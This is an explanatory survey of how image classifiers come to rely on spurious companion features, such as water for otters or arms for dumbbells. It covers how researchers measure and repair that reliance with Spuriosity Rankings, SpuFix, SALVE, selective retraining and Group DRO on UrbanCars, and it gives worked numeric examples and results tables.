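*Spuriosity Rankings* measures reliance on companion features by sorting photographs the developer already has. For each of a category's companion units, it takes the unit's activation on a photograph, subtracts the unit's average activation in the category, and divides by the standard deviation. The average of these results across the units is the photograph's "spuriosity". If the otter category has two companion units, both for water, and a photograph activates them 2 and 1 standard deviations above average, its spuriosity is 1.5.

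The "spurious gap" is a network's accuracy on a category's ten highest-ranked test photographs minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. The researchers measured it for 89 networks and the 357 ImageNet categories with a known companion unit. Every network did worse without the companions, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points. The variance in gaps was about three times as large between categories as between networks, and categories with large gaps in one network tended to have large gaps in others. This supports using companions found in one robust model to audit other networks trained on ImageNet.

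However, the photographs can differ in more than the presence of water. Otters on land may be farther from the camera or in less familiar poses than otters in water, which would widen the gap even for a network that ignores water. If edited photographs showed the same effect, this explanation would be less likely, because the edits change the water but not the otter.

The gap was negative in 15.7% of the categories, so networks did worse there when the companion was strong. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs with the most prominent companion, the body of a car. Those photographs often show a whole car, so a network that names the type of car gives a reasonable answer. In the five categories with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked photographs contained objects from several categories, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked ones. A negative gap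 may therefore be due to the labelling rather than a fault in the network.

### Removing a component from the class score

Once tests have confirmed a harmful companion, a developer could find the training photographs that contain it and remove them or give them less weight. For ImageNet, this would take a great deal of labelling. Neuhaus and colleagues instead correct the score of the finished network with a method they call SpuFix. It uses the components from neural PCA, whose contributions αₗ(x) add up to the class score fₖ(x), apart from a constant. If Sₖ is the set of components that people have labelled as companions, the repaired score is

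fₖ(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0), summed over the components l in Sₖ

This sets positive contributions from companions to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Negative contributions remain because a photograph with less feeder than average, for example, may have a slightly negative feeder component, and setting it to zero would raise the "hummingbird" score for the lack of a feeder.

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 7.0 for "bee" and 9.0 for "hummingbird", with 3.5 of the 9.0 coming from the feeder component. The odds favour "hummingbird" by about 7.4 to 1. The repair removes the 3.5, so "hummingbird" scores 5.5 and the odds favour "bee" by about 4.5 to 1.

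A clear photograph of a hummingbird at the same feeder might score 14.0 for "hummingbird" before the repair and 10.5 after it, which would still be the highest score. But if the bird is only a blur that adds 1.0 to the original 9.0, the repair lowers the score from 10.0 to 6.5, and the network wrongly labels the photograph "bee". This error occurs because the repair removes evidence that was misleading in the original photograph but is useful in this one.

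If no bird is at the feeder, the repair can prevent the prediction "hummingbird". But ImageNet has no category for feeders, so the network will predict another wrong category unless the developer allows it to give no prediction.

### Transferring the repair to other networks

The components come from one robust model, and other networks have different units. To repair another network, SpuFix looks for a direction in its last layer that varies together with the robust model's feeder component. It runs both networks on the category's training photographs and computes

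b = Σ αₗ(x) × (ψ(x) − the average of ψ), rescaled to length 1

where ψ(x) lists how much each of the other network's last-layer units adds to its class score. Photographs with a strong feeder component have the most influence on b. Directions for different companions in the same category can overlap, so the method separates their contributions before it removes the positive ones. This requires no retraining or further labelling.

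The table shows the results on Spurious ImageNet, where a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0%, 85.9% | 0.917, 0.925 |
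| ViT-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 88.2%, 88.2% | 0.912, 0.914 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943, 0.943 |

The repair closed about 36% of the gap to a perfect score for the robust model, 21% for VOLO-D5, 8% for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, and 2% for the CLIP-based ViT-L. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend it for any ImageNet model because it reduces accuracy so little. They see the robust model's 0.6-point loss as mostly a good sign, because some test photographs labelled "puck" or "balance beam" don't visibly contain the object, and a network can classify those correctly only by relying on the surroundings.

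Still, by this measure, all the repaired networks keep most of their reliance on companions. The test may also favour the repair, because the researchers selected many of the Spurious ImageNet photographs for their high α, the same quantity that SpuFix cuts off. A photograph of a feeder that the component detects only weakly would be less likely to appear in the test, and the repair would have less effect on it.

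### Editing the weights with SALVE

SpuFix adds a calculation to every prediction. *SALVE*, published in December 2025, instead changes the network's weights permanently. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the layer before the output and finds the features that are most active on average for each category. To check what a feature responds to, it optimizes an image to activate the feature and makes attribution maps for real photographs. In one example, the optimized image developed from noise into circles and then into something like a golf ball.

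The autoencoder also provides a number cⱼ for each unit j in the layer, which describes how strongly the chosen feature involves that unit. To suppress the feature, SALVE multiplies the unit's weight by

max(0, 1 − s|cⱼ|)

where s is the strength of the edit. If |cⱼ| is 0.5, a strength of 1 halves the weight, and a strength of 2 or more removes it. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature.

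The main experiments used a ResNet-18 adapted to ten ImageNet categories. Suppressing the strongest "church" feature lowered accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other categories. This shows precise control over the network, but it removes a feature that is properly part of the category. A useful repair would make the network ignore arms and still recognise dumbbells.

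The closest example involves a feature for towers, which responded to churches and some petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, apparently because the network also recognised churches by other features, such as stained glass. The network therefore relied on a tower-like shape to recognise older, column-shaped pumps. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which suggests that the tower feature had counted as evidence against chain saws.

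SALVE also measures reliance, as the smallest strength of suppression that reduces a class score to zero, ignoring the constant. For weak edits, this threshold is approximately

(class score) / Σ |cⱼ| × (unit j's contribution to the class score)

For example, if the class score is 6 and the sum is 3, the threshold is about 2. If the sum is 4, the network depends more on the feature, and the threshold falls to about 1.5. A low threshold can therefore identify photographs that the network classifies mainly by one feature, but a person still has to decide whether that feature is a companion.

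Each edit changes a unit's weight for every photograph, including those where something else activates the unit. If arms and dumbbells activate many of the same units, suppressing arms will also weaken the response to dumbbells. SpuFix has a similar problem when a component mixes the two, but it has no effect on photographs in which the component is at or below average. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, more of SALVE's features were shared between categories, and edits had larger side effects.

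### Changing the training photographs

Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested fixing the problem by adding photographs of dumbbells without arms. The constructed collection, in which 900 of 1,000 dumbbell photographs and 5% of the others show an arm, illustrates how many might be needed. Adding 800 armless dumbbell photographs would bring the share with arms down to half. An arm would still multiply the odds of "dumbbell" by 10, down from 18, because arms would remain much rarer in the other photographs. To make arms useless as evidence, the developer would have to add 17,000 armless dumbbell photographs in total.

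The alternative is to add photographs of arms without dumbbells, which also teaches the network directly that an arm alone isn't a dumbbell. If the dumbbell photographs stay the same, however, arms would have to appear in 90% of the other photographs to become useless for recognizing dumbbells. Developers can use both kinds of photograph and adjust how often each appears in training.

*Spuriosity Rankings* tests an easier version that uses only existing photographs. The researchers retrained the last layer of five networks on 100 training photographs from each of the 357 categories, choosing those with the weakest companion features. They kept the earlier layers fixed because previous research suggested that these usually represent the object well enough already. Retraining took minutes, and they stopped it when the spurious gap fell below 5 points.

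The gap shrank by 10 to 20 percentage points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per category did not close the gap, so the choice of photographs mattered. Retraining on photographs that the network had misclassified did not close it either, and lowered accuracy more.

The gap narrowed partly because the retrained networks were far less accurate than the originals on photographs with strong companions. Suppose accuracy on otters is 90% in water and 70% on land. If a repair changes these to 80% and 77%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, but 10 points of that 17-point reduction come from lower accuracy in water. A developer should therefore check both accuracies as well as the gap.

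The retraining photographs also all contained the object, so they trained the network on otters on land but not on water without otters. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the companion has stopped being harmful. Showing that would require a separate test, such as Spurious ImageNet.

### When one repair makes another error worse

Photographs often contain several companion features at once. To study this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting a car onto a background and adding another object beside it. A network had to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did the added object, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars. In only 0.25% of the images, neither matched.

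One repair they tested was Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to groups of photographs on which the network does badly. It requires each photograph to be labeled with its group. The last three columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell below the ordinary test accuracy.

| Training | Ordinary test accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
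| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When only one companion was labeled, Group DRO reduced the errors caused by that companion but more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, because suppressing one shortcut seems to strengthen another.

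Similar effects appeared on ImageNet, but they were often small. For example, training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three photographs.

Alavi offers an explanation that does not require the network to rely more on the second companion. Suppose the car's shape adds 3 to the correct category's lead, a matching background adds 4 and a matching object adds 2. A misleading background or object subtracts the same amount. A city car on a country road next to a fire hydrant then has a lead of 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the network classifies it correctly. A repair that removes the influence of objects changes the lead to 3 − 4 = −1, and the network misclassifies the car. The background has the same influence as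 before, but the hydrant no longer offsets it.

The same repair helps photographs in which both companions are misleading, raising their lead from 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in a simple linear model, removing a companion's influence can lower accuracy on some groups but never on the worst one. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern. Using labels for one companion made the drop in accuracy larger when only the other was misleading, but smaller when both were.

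Alavi also tested the explanation on photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, with a watermark as a second companion. Removing the background's influence lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark's influence lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repair, 85.8% with the watermark repair, and 98.2% with both. These results support the explanation, although a real network could also learn to rely more on the remaining companion during retraining. Measuring how much the score changes with the background before and after a repair would distinguish the two effects.

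Li and colleagues' remedy, called Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited photograph. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new photograph contains and combines the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method's ordinary accuracy was 96.7%, and it dropped by only 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. But the method requires every type of companion feature to be identified in advance, and its training edits swapped backgrounds and objects in much the same way as the researchers had done to create the test.

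### Useful context and the durability of repairs

Even a repair that covers every known companion feature can lower accuracy if the object is hard to recognise. In the constructed example of a dumbbell under a towel, the arm raised the chance of "dumbbell" from 17% to 78%, and a network that ignored arms would lose that evidence. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing spurious features reduced accuracy and affected some groups more than others.

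Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs shows a similar trade-off. In a version with four artificial signals, an ordinary network was 99.2% accurate on a normal test but always wrong on its worst group. Training on pictures with all four signals randomised raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%. This network could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so randomising the signals also lost correct answers that had depended on them.

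A repair may not extend to companions that nobody has found. When Alavi used eight signals and randomised only four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the others were misleading. A developer who reduces a network's reliance on arms to recognise dumbbells should therefore also test gym floors and mirrors, even if the network handled them well before the repair.

Training on automatically edited photographs can also increase reliance on the companion feature if some edits are faulty. In the bird experiment, Alavi deliberately included edits that swapped the bird for one of the other type but kept the old label. When 5% of the edits were faulty and only the background had been randomised, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Faulty edits make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the watermark becomes more useful. Checking a sample of edits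 before training caught this fault. In a related test, accuracy on the worst group was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it.

Exact edits are easy in these experiments because the researchers assembled the pictures from separate parts. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1% with exact edits, but only to 72.0% with edits from an image generator. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair without relying on gender, worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with generated edits, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training. A developer working with ordinary photographs would more likely have to rely on generated edits, unless someone had already outlined the objects.

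Later training could also undo a repair. If a developer suppresses the arm feature and then continues training on the original photographs, arms will still help predict the label "dumbbell", so the network could learn to rely on them again. Similarly, most networks in the Spurious ImageNet results lost part of the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet-21k after further training on ordinary ImageNet. SpuFix also depends on directions in a particular network's last layer, so a developer would need to recompute them after retraining.
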